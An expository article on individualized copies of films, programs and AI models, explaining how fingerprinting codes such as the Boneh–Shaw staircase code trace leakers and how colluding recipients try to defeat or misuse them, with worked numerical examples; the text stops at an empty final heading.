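# Collusion attacks on individualized copies and the fingerprinting codes that resist them

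## Why distributors make every copy different

An individualized copy of a film, program or AI model is one that the distributor has deliberately made different from the copies other people receive. The differences are usually too slight to notice. The distributor might make some pixels a shade brighter, put two program instructions in the opposite order, or slightly shift some of the numbers that make up a model. Every recipient still gets the same film, or a program that does the same work. Distributors individualize copies to trace leaks and to keep an attack on one copy from working on all the others.

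A distributor puts a distinct mark, called a fingerprint, in each copy and records who received it, so that a copy leaked to a file-sharing site can be traced to a recipient. *Proteus* (Anckaert, Jakubowski and Venkatesan, 2006) defines a watermark as a secret message embedded in a cover work, and a fingerprint as a watermark whose message differs from copy to copy. Ideally, fingerprints also prevent leaks. Shaw and Boneh (1994), in *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data*, expected the threat of detection to deter people from releasing their copies.

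The other reason is to make a successful attack on one copy harder to reuse on the rest. When a million people run identical copies of a program, anyone who defeats the licence check in one has defeated it in all. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, used the phrase "Break-Once, Run Everywhere" for this problem in copy-protected discs. *SoK*, a survey of automated software diversity by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues (2014), describes the same problem with security holes. An attacker can download the program that the victims run, probe it at leisure, and use whatever works against all of them. If every installation differs, the attacker has to adapt the attack to each one.

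Anckaert and colleagues assumed that someone would eventually break any protection, and tried to limit how useful a break would be. Their Proteus system rewrites a program for a custom instruction set that can differ between copies, which makes it hard to reuse a method of tampering with one copy on another. It slowed programs so much that they advised against using it in performance-critical code. Diversity alone also does little to stop someone from cracking one copy and distributing it. To counter this, they suggested updates tailored to each legitimate copy. A fingerprint would at least show whose copy had been cracked.

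A fingerprint can go anywhere in the work as long as the distributor can read it later, but a difference meant to stop attacks has to change something the attack depends on. Distributors can use both together. Anckaert and colleagues note that the usual way to hinder people who compare fingerprinted programs is to diversify the rest of the program too, so that the comparison reveals many differences besides the fingerprint.

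### The code and the embedding

A tracing scheme has two layers, a code and an embedding. The code assigns each recipient a codeword, which is a string with one symbol, often just 0 or 1, for each marked position. The embedding hides those symbols in a carrier, such as the pixels of a film or the numbers inside a model. In the textbook chapter *Traitor Tracing*, Furon treats watermarking as the transmission layer and the code as an application on top of it.

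*Iterative single Tardos decoder with controlled probability of false positive* (Meerwald and Furon, 2011) describes the simplest form of the arrangement, in which the content is split into blocks that each carry a 0 or a 1. A studio could prepare two versions of every scene, indistinguishable to a viewer, and use each recipient's codeword to choose which versions to splice together. Twenty scenes would yield just over a million different copies.

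*Fingerprinting Long Forgiving Messages* (Blakley, Meadows and Purdy, 1986) states two competing requirements for embedding the marks. They must alter little enough of the work that they do not spoil it, but enough that random noise cannot erase them without spoiling it. The paper calls a message "forgiving" if it stays readable, and not jarring, with up to 0.1% of it altered, as television does.

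The code needs a secret, which Barg, Blakley and Kabatiansky (2003), in *Digital Fingerprinting Codes*, take to be a key that selects the particular code in use. They assume that everyone knows how the distributor generates the codewords.

The embedding and the code can fail independently. If heavy compression destroys the symbols, the embedding has failed, and even the best code is useless. If the distributor reads every symbol correctly but the resulting string belongs to nobody or to the wrong person, the code has failed.

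### One leak, from mark to accusation

In January 2004 the FBI arrested a man in Illinois over films that had appeared on the Internet, many of them before their release in cinemas or on DVD. Many came from "screeners", the copies that studios send to members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences who vote on the Oscars. According to the FBI's *Chicago Man Arrested For Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004), the screeners carried a new digital watermark that identified the individual tape, which let investigators trace it to its recipient. The Los Angeles Times' *Screener Ends Up on the Internet* (2004) reported that the copy of *Something's Gotta Give* that circulated online bore several identifying marks, some visible and some hidden.

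The recipient was Carmine Caridi, an actor and a member of the Academy for about 22 years. The watermark on seven films pointed to Caridi, who admitted sending screeners to Russell Sprague, the man in Illinois, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2004). Sprague had digitized the tapes and made DVDs from them, and analysts could still read the marks in the files online. Sprague pleaded guilty to criminal copyright infringement. The Academy expelled Caridi, and a court ordered him to pay $300,000, the maximum of $150,000 for each of two films, according to Warner Bros.'s *Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners* (2004).

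The mark identified only Caridi. A fingerprint identifies the copy that leaked and, through the distributor's records, the person who was supposed to have it. Finding out who passed it on takes ordinary investigation. Even linking the copy to its recipient requires trust in the distributor, who may hold the same copy. *ZK-Trace* (2026), which describes a scheme for tracing copies of a shared AI model, acknowledges that the scheme cannot tell a leak by the server from a leak by the recipient, because the server keeps every copy it issues.

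For a case like Caridi's, the code can be a plain serial number. It only has to differ from one recipient to the next, which takes about log₂ n bits for n recipients, or 14 bits for ten thousand people and 20 for a million. The digital cinema specification requires a mark of at least 35 bits. Of these, 16 give the time of the showing to within a quarter of an hour, and 19 give the place, which is enough for 524,288 places. The same 35 bits recur in every five minutes of film, so damage to one stretch does not matter much.

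A serial number is enough against a lone leaker, who sees only one version of each scene and, with nothing to compare it with, cannot tell which details are marks. The leaker can only degrade the whole copy and hope to destroy the marks, so the embedding must be designed to survive that. Barg and colleagues treat it as obvious that a single user cannot resell a copy without the risk that the distributor will track them down.

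### When the copy is an AI model

Current AI models consist mostly of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments, and fine-tuning shifts them somewhat through further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A distributor can use fine-tuning to add a fingerprint, and a leaker can use it to try to remove one. *ZK-Trace* lists fine-tuning among a leaker's expected edits, along with pruning (removing some of the weights), quantization (storing them with less precision) and added noise. Tracing is white-box if the tracer can obtain the suspect model's file and read its weights. Often the suspect model runs on somebody else's server, and the tracer can only send it queries and read the responses. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) starts from this situation. Tracing of this kind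 is black-box, and it commonly relies on triggers, chosen inputs to which the marked model gives an assigned, unusual response. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023) presents both forms for neural networks, with little effect on the models' ordinary performance.

In the tracing literature, a fingerprint is a deliberate mark, but some recent work on language models uses the word for nearly the opposite. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) classes deliberate changes to a model as watermarking and uses "fingerprinting" to mean finding questions that identify an unmodified model. The inherent traits these questions reveal can show that a suspect model descends from a given original, but not which customer's copy leaked if all the customers received the same one.

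Models do leak from customers. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted the files of an unannounced language model, "miqu-1-70b", on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* (2024) reported that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, then said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old Mistral model. Mensch did not say that the watermark had identified the customer, or that each customer's watermark was different, so the episode is better evidence that models leak than that individualized watermarks can trace the leaks.

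Distributing different copies can also contain attacks on machine learning models. An attacker can often alter an input slightly so that a model misclassifies it, and if everyone has the same model, an input that fools one copy fools them all. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) proposed that a seller give each buyer a different copy for this reason. Giving the copies different weights is not enough. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tried the easiest version of the idea, retraining the same detector from a different random start, and found that altered files built to fool one model still fooled the other. An attacker who trained several such models and built files to fool all of them did nearly as well as one with direct access to the target.

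*Adaptive Attractors* (2023) distinguishes a replication attack, in which the attacker works on one copy and tries the result on a victim's copy, from a collusion attack, in which the attacker pools several buyers' copies. The 2021 proposal had tested a simple form of collusion, keeping only the inputs that fooled every pooled copy. Its individualized models still resisted the attack better than identical or independently retrained ones, though it left a defence designed against collusion to future work.

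### Coalitions and the two errors

A coalition is a group of c recipients who pool their copies to make a pirate copy that nobody can trace. By comparing their copies, they can find positions where the copies differ and choose which version to use at each one. A coalition can defeat serial numbers this way. Suppose recipients 5 and 6 have the binary codewords 0101 and 0110, which differ only in the last two symbols. Taking the third symbol from recipient 5 and the fourth from recipient 6 gives 0100, which is the codeword of recipient 4, who was not involved.

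Naming recipient 4 would be a false accusation. The opposite failure, missed detection, is naming no member of the coalition. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) formally defines success. Let C be the coalition, and let the tracing procedure return a set of accused recipients. The procedure succeeds if it accuses at least one member of C and nobody outside C. (A person who holds several copies counts as several recipients.) It does not have to accuse the whole coalition, which is reasonable because a member whose copy contributed nothing to the pirate copy left no trace in it.

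With binary symbols, a distributor generally can't identify colluders with certainty, as Barg and colleagues explain, so it has to decide how much of each error to accept. The permitted probability of a false accusation is usually written ε. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues (2006) let the distributor set the two error rates separately and favor setting them very far apart. They argue that false accusations have to be extremely rare because otherwise "all accusations become dubious" and the scheme is unworkable.

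The probability of accusing any innocent recipient is higher than the probability of accusing a particular one, and the gap grows with the number of recipients. If a test has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly accusing each innocent person, using it on ten thousand recipients will produce about ten false accusations for every pirate copy, perhaps more than the number of guilty people. Someone who is accused can lose a career and $300,000. To keep the chance of any false accusation below one in a million, it suffices to hold the rate for each person to one in ten billion.

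Missed detection is easier to tolerate because, as Škorić and colleagues point out, the owner can gather evidence from several works. If a scheme misses half the time and the misses are independent, a coalition that leaks ten films has about a one in a thousand chance of escaping every time. A scheme that misses some leaks also still deters colluders. In *BlackCATT* (2026), a black-box scheme for tracing AI models, the colluders cannot reliably estimate their own risk. However, the argument from repeated leaks suits a film studio better than a model developer. A studio sends out new titles every year, but a single leak of the weights may be a developer's entire loss, and there may be no second copy to provide evidence.

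### Early history

Neal Wagner's *Fingerprinting* (1983) classified fingerprints in four independent ways and sketched a statistical analysis of fingerprints that somebody has altered. It defined a perfect fingerprint as one that nobody can make unrecognizable without making the object unusable. Blakley, Meadows and Purdy, then at Texas A&M University, doubted that digital data could have such a fingerprint, since a pirate could compare copies. At the CRYPTO conference in 1985, they proposed a scheme with a weaker but definite guarantee, which specified how many copies a pirate would need to defeat it.

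The construction by Blakley and colleagues fixes a number k and reserves a set of positions for every possible group of at most k recipients. The distributor changes a group's positions only in its members' copies. A pirate who compares 2k + 1 copies can restore the original by taking the majority version at each position, because at most k recipients share any change. With 2k or fewer copies, the pirate cannot always tell which version is the changed one. Flipping the doubtful positions removes one recipient's marks but adds others that point to the rest of the pirate's copies. The proof covers only a pirate who flips each such block of positions whole. Blakley and colleagues did not prove the case of a pirate who flips random parts of a block, and argued only that large enough sets of positions would make success improbable.

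The fingerprints had to be long because the number of groups grows very rapidly with k. For 27,000 copies, a scheme that takes 31 pooled copies to defeat would need more than 10⁵⁰ marked positions in each fingerprint. The workaround was to combine three small codes, one for the sales region, one for the shop and one for the individual copy. A pirate who bought copies in several regions would then reveal the regions but no longer the exact shops.

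Dan Boneh and James Shaw found a way to make codes much shorter by accepting a small probability of error. Their work appeared as a technical report in 1994, as an extended abstract at CRYPTO in 1995, and in full as *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (Boneh and Shaw, 1998). Their work relies on the marking assumption, which is that a coalition cannot change a mark at a position where all its copies agree.

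## What comparing several copies reveals

Because of the marking assumption, a coalition has to start by finding the positions where its copies differ. The members align their copies, compare them from beginning to end, and list every difference. The distributor meant everyone to have the same work, so each difference is probably a mark or part of a protection.

Copies of a film are easy to line up, because a frame number and a screen position identify the same pixel in every copy. Collberg and Thomborson (1999), in *Software Watermarking*, sketched the same attack on programs, in which a pirate compares three fingerprinted copies, locates the fingerprints and reconstructs the original. Collberg, Thomborson and Townsend, in *Dynamic Graph-Based Software Fingerprinting*, point out that a pirate who has found the marks could instead cut them out, garble them or add new ones.

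The list of differences also shows which copies agree with each other. Blakley and colleagues had their pirate group the positions by which copies differ from the rest. With three copies and two symbols, there are only three groups, because exactly one copy differs from the other two at each listed position. Where copy 1 differs, the distributor altered either copy 1 or both of the others. If a studio has made two equally good versions of a scene, neither is the original, and the coalition cannot tell which version represents the symbol 1.

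### How fast the marks come to light

Suppose the distributor chooses every symbol of every codeword by tossing a fair coin. At any one position, c copies all have 0 with probability (1/2)^c, and all have 1 with the same probability. The position therefore stays hidden with probability 2 × (1/2)^c, or 2^(1−c), and the share of positions that the coalition can detect is on average

1 − 2^(1−c).

Comparing two copies exposes 50% of the marked positions, comparing three exposes 75%, five 94% and ten 99.8%. Each additional copy halves the number still hidden. Of 1,000 marked positions, five copies leave about 60 hidden and ten leave about two.

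The distributor can slow the exposure of positions by making one symbol rare. If 1 comes up with probability p, comparing c copies exposes a share 1 − p^c − (1 − p)^c of the positions. With p at 1%, five copies expose only about 5%. But about 99 recipients in 100 then have the same symbol at each position, so most of these positions do little to tell recipients apart. Tardos codes use a mix of positions, with one symbol rare at some and both symbols common at others.

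The formula does not hold for codewords that follow a pattern. Collberg and Thomborson give the example of a 64-bit software fingerprint with a 32-bit customer number and 16 bits each for the vendor and the product. All buyers of one product have the same vendor and product numbers, so even a very large coalition of them can expose at most 32 of the 64 bits. If the vendor numbers its customers in sequence, the first thousand differ only in the last ten bits. Comparing their copies cannot expose the other 54 bits, but those bits do not help tell the thousand customers apart.

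### What stays hidden

Comparison cannot reveal anything that is identical in all the coalition's copies. Fingerprint positions where the members happen to have the same symbol therefore stay hidden, though another recipient's copy may expose some of them. Comparison also cannot reveal protections that are identical in every recipient's copy, such as a licence check or watermark, however many recipients join.

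An attacker who has one unmarked original can compare it with a marked copy to find the marks common to all copies as well as the individual ones. In lecture slides on software watermarks, Thomborson (2000) counted this comparison as a collusive attack too.

*A Dual Watermarking and Fingerprinting System* (Kirovski, Malvar and Yacobi, 2001) describes a way to trace attackers even though every copy of a film is identical. Each copy carries the same watermark, which marks the film as needing a licence, but each player detects it with a different secret key. The key is the watermark plus a large amount of random noise unique to that player. Comparing copies of the film therefore reveals nothing, and an attacker has to break into a player and extract its key. The attacker can then use the key to alter the film so that this player no longer detects the watermark, but the alteration contains the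 key's noise, which identifies the player.

A coalition can still attack this system by pooling keys instead of films. It combines many keys so that the noise cancels, then subtracts the resulting estimate of the watermark from the film. In one example from Kirovski and colleagues, a coalition needed 133 keys to cut the average detector reading to a quarter of its normal value. Subtracting the estimate at double strength reduced this to 24 keys but damaged the film more. The researchers assumed that the watermark would survive ordinary processing of the film, such as compression and filtering.

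### Comparing programs

Copies of a program are harder to line up than copies of a film, because changing one line of source code can shift the address of everything after it and lead the compiler to arrange other parts of the program differently. Diffing tools, which compare programs, therefore match the copies in stages. They first pair up functions, the named units of a program. Within each pair, they match basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with one way in and one way out. Some tools also match single instructions. Any code left unmatched is a possible difference between the copies.

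Programmers and compilers can arrange some parts of a program in any order, and the chosen order can carry a fingerprint. Collberg and colleagues explain that m items whose order does not matter can store log₂(m!) bits. For instance, a switch statement with three branches can be written in six orders, which is enough to distinguish six customers. Comparing two copies with different orders would reveal the mark, but a pirate with only one copy can shuffle the branches of every switch statement in the program and destroy the mark without locating it. The security analysis by Collberg and colleagues covers such attacks on a single copy, but not collusion.

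The usual defence against comparison, as Anckaert and colleagues noted, is to vary the rest of the program as well. In *Protecting your software updates*, Coppens, De Sutter and De Bosschere measured how much this hinders diffing tools, using security updates rather than fingerprints. An attacker who compares a program before and after an update can find the flaw that the update repairs and exploit it on machines that don't yet have the update. As with a fingerprint, the attacker is looking for a few meaningful differences in a large program.

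Coppens and colleagues tested diffing tools on four updates, the smallest of which changed only four constants in the compiled program. They knew which instructions mattered in each update, so they could check the tools' results. On ordinary compiled programs, the tool BinDiff missed the smallest update altogether. On the other three, with the best settings, it ruled out more than 99.98% of the irrelevant instructions. They then rebuilt the programs with a tool that applied common compiler transformations at random, and ran 3,200 comparisons. The diffing tools could still find all the relevant instructions, but only if the attacker inspected about 10% of the program. In a program of 100,000 instructions, that is about 10,000 to read instead of fewer than 100.

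At the milder of two settings, this protection made the programs 20% larger and 20% to 39% slower. The updates the vendor would have to send out typically became 10 to 100 times larger. The stronger setting had higher overhead and added little protection. Coppens and colleagues concluded that random variation was effective, though not necessarily efficient.

The hundredfold increase does not carry over directly to fingerprints. A fingerprint stored in the order of some branches would be even harder to pick out from other harmless rearrangements than a security update, because it does not change what the program does. But a pirate can remove a fingerprint without picking it out. Coppens and colleagues expected attackers to respond to diversification with normalization, rewriting both programs in a standard form before comparing them. If the standard form fixes the order of the branches, normalization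 also erases the fingerprint. They doubted that anyone could normalize a program completely, because compilers rely on information, such as the types of variables, that the finished program no longer contains.

Matching tools have improved since that experiment, and Coppens and colleagues, who ran it, said that each advance would call for a new measurement. *ORCAS* (2025) tested a newer method on programs compiled with and without obfuscation (deliberate scrambling of the code). The method matched scrambled functions to plain ones better than an earlier tool, HermesSim, and its lead was largest, at 12.1%, when all the kinds of scrambling were combined. Harmless variation still causes problems, however. *EXHIB* (2026), a benchmark that sorts such differences by their source, found that performance can vary greatly with the kind of program. *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity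 Detection Techniques* (2025) found that even the best tools often fail when a compiler has copied the body of one function into another. Their ranking scores also fell by 2.1 to 15.1 percentage points when the number of candidate functions rose from 10,000 to 100,000.

*ΔBreakpad* (2017), a paper on crash reports from diversified programs, mentions that some companies already vary their code at major releases to hide where the valuable new features are. It adds that varying only the data stored in a program gives weak protection, and that the code itself has to vary. In *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection*, Abrath, Coppens and colleagues (2020) removed parts of the code from the installed program. A server sends the missing parts while the program is running, and can send different versions to different users or at different times. A coalition can't find these parts by comparing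 installed files, so it has to capture them from running programs. The method works only for programs that are always online.

### Filling the positions that differ

Once the members know where their copies differ, they must choose what to put at each of these positions. Barg and colleagues compare several assumptions about what a coalition can write. The narrowest allows only symbols that appear at that position in the coalition's own copies, while a wider one allows any symbol in the alphabet. If the symbols are four shades of grey, for example, members who have the first and third shades might be able to make the second. Either assumption can also allow erasure, which leaves a symbol that the distributor cannot read.

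With only two symbols, these assumptions are all equivalent. At a detectable position, the coalition has both a 0 and a 1, so allowing it to write other symbols from the alphabet gives it no new options. Erasing a symbol does not help either, because the distributor can read every erased symbol as a 0, which the coalition could have written there anyway.

*Capacities and Capacity-Achieving Decoders for Various Fingerprinting Games* (Laarhoven, 2014) describes an attack by the probability that the coalition writes a 1 when z of its c copies have a 1. Under the marking assumption, this probability is 0 when z is 0 and 1 when z is c. The coalition can choose this probability for every value of z in between.

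Suppose that recipients A, B and C have the codewords 11001, 10100 and 10011. All three have a 1 in the first position, so they cannot detect it. They can detect the other four. The common rules give these results:

| Rule | What the coalition writes at a detectable position | Pirate codeword |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | The symbol that most of its copies have | 10001 |
| Minority | The symbol that fewest of its copies have | 11110 |
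| Interleaving | The symbol from a member chosen at random for that position | 10111, for example |
| Coin flip | 0 or 1 with equal probability | 11010, for example |
| Fixed symbol (here 1) | Always 1 | 11111 |
| Erasure | Something unreadable | 1???? |

Interleaving is the easiest attack to carry out on a film, since the members only have to splice together scenes from randomly chosen copies. If z of the c members have a 1, the attack writes a 1 with probability z/c. The majority and minority attacks need a way to break ties when the coalition has an even number of members, so Laarhoven assumes an odd number. To write a fixed symbol, the coalition has to know which version stands for 1. This may be obvious if a 1 means that the distributor added something and a 0 means that it did not, but the coalition can't tell if the two versions of a scene are interchangeable.

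The rules differ greatly in how closely the pirate codeword resembles the members' codewords. Suppose again that the distributor tosses a fair coin for each symbol, and that it accuses whoever agrees with the pirate copy at the most positions. An innocent person agrees at half of them on average. When three people collude, each of them agrees at 75% of the positions on average under the majority rule, and at 67% under interleaving. Under the minority rule, each agrees at only 50%, so this test cannot distinguish them from innocent people. All three members agree with the pirate copy at the quarter of positions that they cannot detect, and only one of the three agrees at each of the rest, which gives 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2.

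The minority rule can also lower agreement enough to expose the colluders. With five colluders, each member's copy agrees with the pirate copy at only 37.5% of positions on average, so a distributor could find them by looking for unusually low agreement. A code that must resist all of these rules therefore needs a better test than counting matches.

### Framing an innocent recipient

Suppose a fourth recipient, D, took no part in the collusion but has the codeword 10111, which interleaving produced in the table. The distributor would find that the pirate copy matches D at all five positions and C, the closest colluder, at only four.

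The coalition can frame D by accident. If it copies each symbol from a randomly chosen member, it produces D's codeword with probability 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 5%. If it knows D's codeword, it can frame D every time by taking the second and third symbols from B and the last two from C.

With two symbols, a coalition can reproduce an outsider's codeword exactly if it matches the members' codewords at every position where they all agree. A, B and C can therefore frame any outsider whose codeword begins with 1. Of the 16 such codewords, 13 belong to none of the three. Someone with 00111 is safe from an exact match, because the coalition cannot change the first symbol to 0.

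Longer codewords make exact framing less likely. If the symbols are random, a position protects an outsider when all c members of the coalition have the same symbol there, which has probability 2^(1−c), and the outsider has the other symbol, which has probability 1/2. The chance that none of m positions protects the outsider is therefore (1 − 2^(−c))^m. For three colluders, this is 51% with five positions and less than two in a million with 100, although the coalition could still frame one or two people among a million recipients. Ten colluders could frame 91% of outsiders with 100 positions, and 38% even with 1,000. If the distributor accuses people on partial resemblance, a coalition can frame someone without an exact match.

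Framing a particular person requires knowing their codeword, which is one reason to keep the code secret. Barg and colleagues show that if the distributor uses a single code that everyone knows, two colluders can pick any third recipient and write, at each position, the symbol that at least two of the three codewords share. They can always do this because where their copies agree, they already have the majority symbol, and where their copies differ, they have both symbols to choose from. Any two of the three recipients could have produced the same pirate copy, so the distributor can't tell from its codeword which two did. Any method the distributor uses to name one of the three will fail at least a third of the time against some pair of colluders.

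## The marking assumption and the Boneh–Shaw code

To prove that a code resists collusion, its designer must specify exactly what a coalition can write. Under the marking assumption, if a coalition has codewords x₁ to x_c, the pirate codeword must have their common symbol at every position where all c codewords agree.

A coalition's envelope is the set of words it can write. With two symbols and D detectable positions, the envelope contains 2^D words, or 3^D if the coalition can also make symbols unreadable. The codewords of recipients A, B and C differed at four positions, so unreadable symbols would raise the number from 16 to 81. However, the extra words give a coalition no advantage against a binary code.

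The idea behind the marking assumption comes from software. In *On the Fingerprinting Capacity Under the Marking Assumption*, Anthapadmanabhan, Barg and Dumer describe a fingerprint as redundant digits scattered among the digits of the work, in the same places in every copy. Only these redundant digits can be changed without permanently damaging the work. Where its copies agree, a coalition cannot tell which digits are redundant, so it leaves every digit there unchanged.

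This reasoning is less convincing for a film, where nobody would notice a few altered pixels. Billet and Phan, in *Efficient Traitor Tracing from Collusion Secure Codes*, find the assumption especially sensible for fingerprinted data, since the copies are identical apart from their codewords. Comparing copies therefore reveals the marks, but that gives a coalition no reason to leave the rest of the copy alone. Multimedia research often uses a model that limits how much the coalition can distort the work rather than where it can change it.

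### Why tracing cannot be free of error

As the attack on a publicly known code showed, any two of three recipients with binary codewords u, v and w can write y, the majority word of all three codewords. If the distributor finds y and accuses one recipient, the other two could have written it. If the distributor accuses nobody, it misses the coalition. No tracing procedure can therefore be right about all three pairs.

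Keeping the code secret makes y hard to produce, but not impossible. If two colluders do not know the third codeword, they can toss a coin at each of their D detectable positions, which produces y with probability 2^(−D). This probability is never zero, so every binary code for three or more recipients has some chance of error against two colluders. But with 100 detectable positions, the probability is less than one in 10³⁰. A distributor that keeps the code secret can therefore hope to make errors as rare as it likes.

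Barg and colleagues extended the argument to larger coalitions. If everyone knows the code, any c of 2c − 1 recipients can write the majority word of the whole group, and any tracing procedure fails against some such coalition with probability at least (c − 1)/(2c − 1). This bound is 1/3 for two colluders and 2/5 for three, and it approaches 1/2 as coalitions grow. If the distributor instead picks secretly from K codes, a coalition can assume the most likely code, which has a probability of at least 1/K. Against two colluders, the error is then at least 1/(3K), so a distributor that permits an error of 1% needs at least 34 possible codes. For the error to fall exponentially with the length of the codewords, the number of possible codes must grow exponentially too.

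The proof works only for two symbols. With three, the codewords u, v and w can all differ at one position, leaving no majority. If the colluders can use only symbols from their own copies, no symbol at that position is available to all three pairs. Barg and colleagues report that codes with at least three symbols can then identify one of two colluders without error. They also show that this advantage disappears if the coalition can make symbols unreadable, because every pair can then produce the same unreadable mark at the position where u, v and w differ.

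### A staircase of blocks

Boneh and Shaw built a binary code that comes as close to certainty as the distributor wishes. For n recipients, it has n − 1 blocks of d positions each. Recipient 1 has 1s everywhere, recipient 2 has 0s in the first block and 1s after that, and each later recipient has one more block of 0s. Recipient n has only 0s. Yilmaz and Ayday (2020), in *Collusion-Resilient Probabilistic Fingerprinting Scheme for Correlated Data*, give a small example with four recipients and blocks of three:

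| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| 3 | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

If the distributor embedded the codewords in this order, a coalition could see where each block began and ended. So the distributor first shuffles the positions, using one secret permutation for all recipients, and reverses the shuffle when it reads a pirate copy. Colluders can still group the positions by which colluders have a 1 there, but they cannot tell apart the positions within a group.

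Recipient s has 0s in block s − 1 and 1s in block s. Everyone earlier in the list has 1s in both blocks, and everyone later has 0s in both. A coalition without recipient s therefore cannot tell the 2d positions in these blocks apart. It can choose how many 1s to write there, but the secret shuffle determines which block each 1 falls in, so on average half land in each. If block s has far more 1s than block s − 1, recipient s was almost certainly involved.

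The tests for recipients 1 and n need no statistics. Only recipient 1 has 1s in the first block, so a single 1 there proves that recipient 1 took part. Similarly, a single 0 in the last block proves that recipient n took part.

The staircase prevents colluders from avoiding all of these tests at once. To avoid incriminating either recipient 1 or recipient n, they need a first block with no 1s and a last block with d 1s, so the number of 1s must rise from 0 to d across the blocks. Peikert, shelat and Smith point out in *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting* that this forces a large gap between some pair of adjacent blocks. If d is large enough, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

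### The tracing test

Let a be the number of 1s in block s − 1 of the pirate codeword, and b the number in block s. The Boneh–Shaw test, slightly rearranged, names recipient s if

b − a > √(2(a + b) ln(2n/ε)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. It appears because the test relies on an exponential bound. If recipient s is innocent, the a + b ones are scattered at random over the two blocks, and the probability that b exceeds a by g or more is at most e^(−g²/(2(a + b))). Setting g equal to the right-hand side of the test makes this ε/(2n).

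This test applies to at most n − 2 innocent recipients, and the tests for recipients 1 and n are never wrong under the marking assumption, so the probability of accusing any innocent person is below ε/2. This bound holds for any number of colluders and any attack rule, as long as the shuffle stays secret.

The length of the blocks matters for the other error. Boneh and Shaw proved that

d = 2n² ln(2n/ε)

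is enough. With n − 1 blocks, the whole codeword has a length of about n³ log(n/ε), up to a constant factor.

### Four recipients and a 1% error

With four recipients and ε = 0.01, 2n/ε is 800, and its natural logarithm is 6.68. Each block needs 2 × 16 × 6.68 = 213.9 positions, which rounds up to 214. (A base-2 logarithm would wrongly give 309.) The three blocks together need 642 positions, whereas a serial number for four recipients takes two bits.

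Suppose recipients 2 and 3 collude. Both have 0s in block 1 and 1s in block 3, so they can detect only the 214 positions of block 2. Since all of these look alike to them, the only choice that affects the outcome is how many 1s to write:

| Number of 1s in block 2 | Recipients the test names |
|---|---|
| 0 to 13 | 3 |
| 14 to 144 | 2 and 3 |
| 145 to 214 | 2 |

If the colluders put few 1s in block 2, the pirate codeword has a steep step between blocks 2 and 3, which implicates recipient 3. If they put many there, the steep step is between blocks 1 and 2, which implicates recipient 2. With an intermediate number, both steps are steep enough to identify a colluder. No choice lets both colluders escape, and the innocent recipients 1 and 4 cannot be accused.

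Suppose recipients 1 and 3 collude instead, and recipient 2 is innocent. Their copies differ throughout blocks 1 and 2, and they cannot tell the two blocks apart. If they toss a coin at each of the 428 positions, each block gets about 107 ones. The ones in block 1 prove that recipient 1 was involved, and the increase from about 107 ones in block 2 to 214 in block 3 is more than enough to name recipient 3. Recipient 2 would also be named only if the shuffle put at least 54 more ones in block 2 than in block 1. The general bound limits the probability of this to 1 in 800, but with about 107 ones per block, the actual probability is less than one in a million.

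The test has to compare the number of 1s in different blocks. Yilmaz and Ayday describe a shortcut that accuses the recipient whose number matches the first block made up entirely of 1s. They note that recipients 1 and 3 could write 010 111 111 by chance and so get recipient 2 accused, and that longer blocks make this rarer. This holds when colluders fill their positions at random. If recipients 1 and 3 instead write 1s everywhere except at one detectable position, the single 0 falls in block 1 half the time, and the shortcut then accuses recipient 2 no matter how long the blocks are. The Boneh–Shaw test ignores a difference of a single 1 between blocks 1 and 2, and accuses recipient 1 because block 1 contains 1s.

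### How much shorter the blocks could be

In the four-recipient example, the test named both colluders over a wide range, which suggests that blocks of 214 are longer than necessary. Suppose the test names nobody. Block 1 then has no 1s, and the thresholds limit how quickly the number can rise after that. Block 2 can have at most 2 ln(2n/ε) ones, block 3 at most 6 ln(2n/ε), and block s at most s(s − 1) ln(2n/ε). The last block must be full, so the test always names someone if

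d > (n − 1)(n − 2) ln(2n/ε).

For four recipients, 41 positions per block are enough, which shortens the code from 642 positions to 123 with the same bound on false accusations. When n is large, the code becomes only about half shorter.

Peikert and colleagues proved that no tracing rule can save more than a constant factor with this code. They considered n recipients and all the coalitions that leave out exactly one of them. Every coalition aims for the same sequence of counts of 1s across the blocks, and the counts rise so smoothly that no step stands out. A coalition without recipient j can recognize every block except j − 1 and j, which it sees as one block of double length. It writes the intended number of 1s in each of the other blocks and fills the double block by tossing biased coins, hoping to get both counts right.

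If the blocks are too short, this works often enough to defeat the distributor. When it works, any of the n coalitions could plausibly have written the pirate codeword, and no recipient belongs to all of them. This extends the majority-word argument from three pairs to n coalitions and makes it probabilistic. Peikert and colleagues conclude that the length must grow at least as fast as c³ log(1/(cε)), where c = n − 1.

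A staircase can be shorter if the distributor expects only some of its n recipients to collude. Fernandez and Cotrina (2006) proved in *Obtaining Asymptotic Fingerprint Codes Through a New Analysis of the Boneh-Shaw Codes* that a length of order nc² log(n/ε) is enough. The codewords of c colluders divide the blocks into at most c + 1 stretches, and the coalition cannot tell apart the blocks within a stretch. Apart from chance variation, the number of 1s can change only at the c boundaries between stretches, so at least one step must be d/c or more, however many innocent recipients there are. With 100 recipients and five colluders, the factor n³, which is a million, becomes nc², which is 2,500. But the length still grows in proportion to the number of recipients, which rules the code out for a film with a million buyers.

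### Few colluders among many recipients

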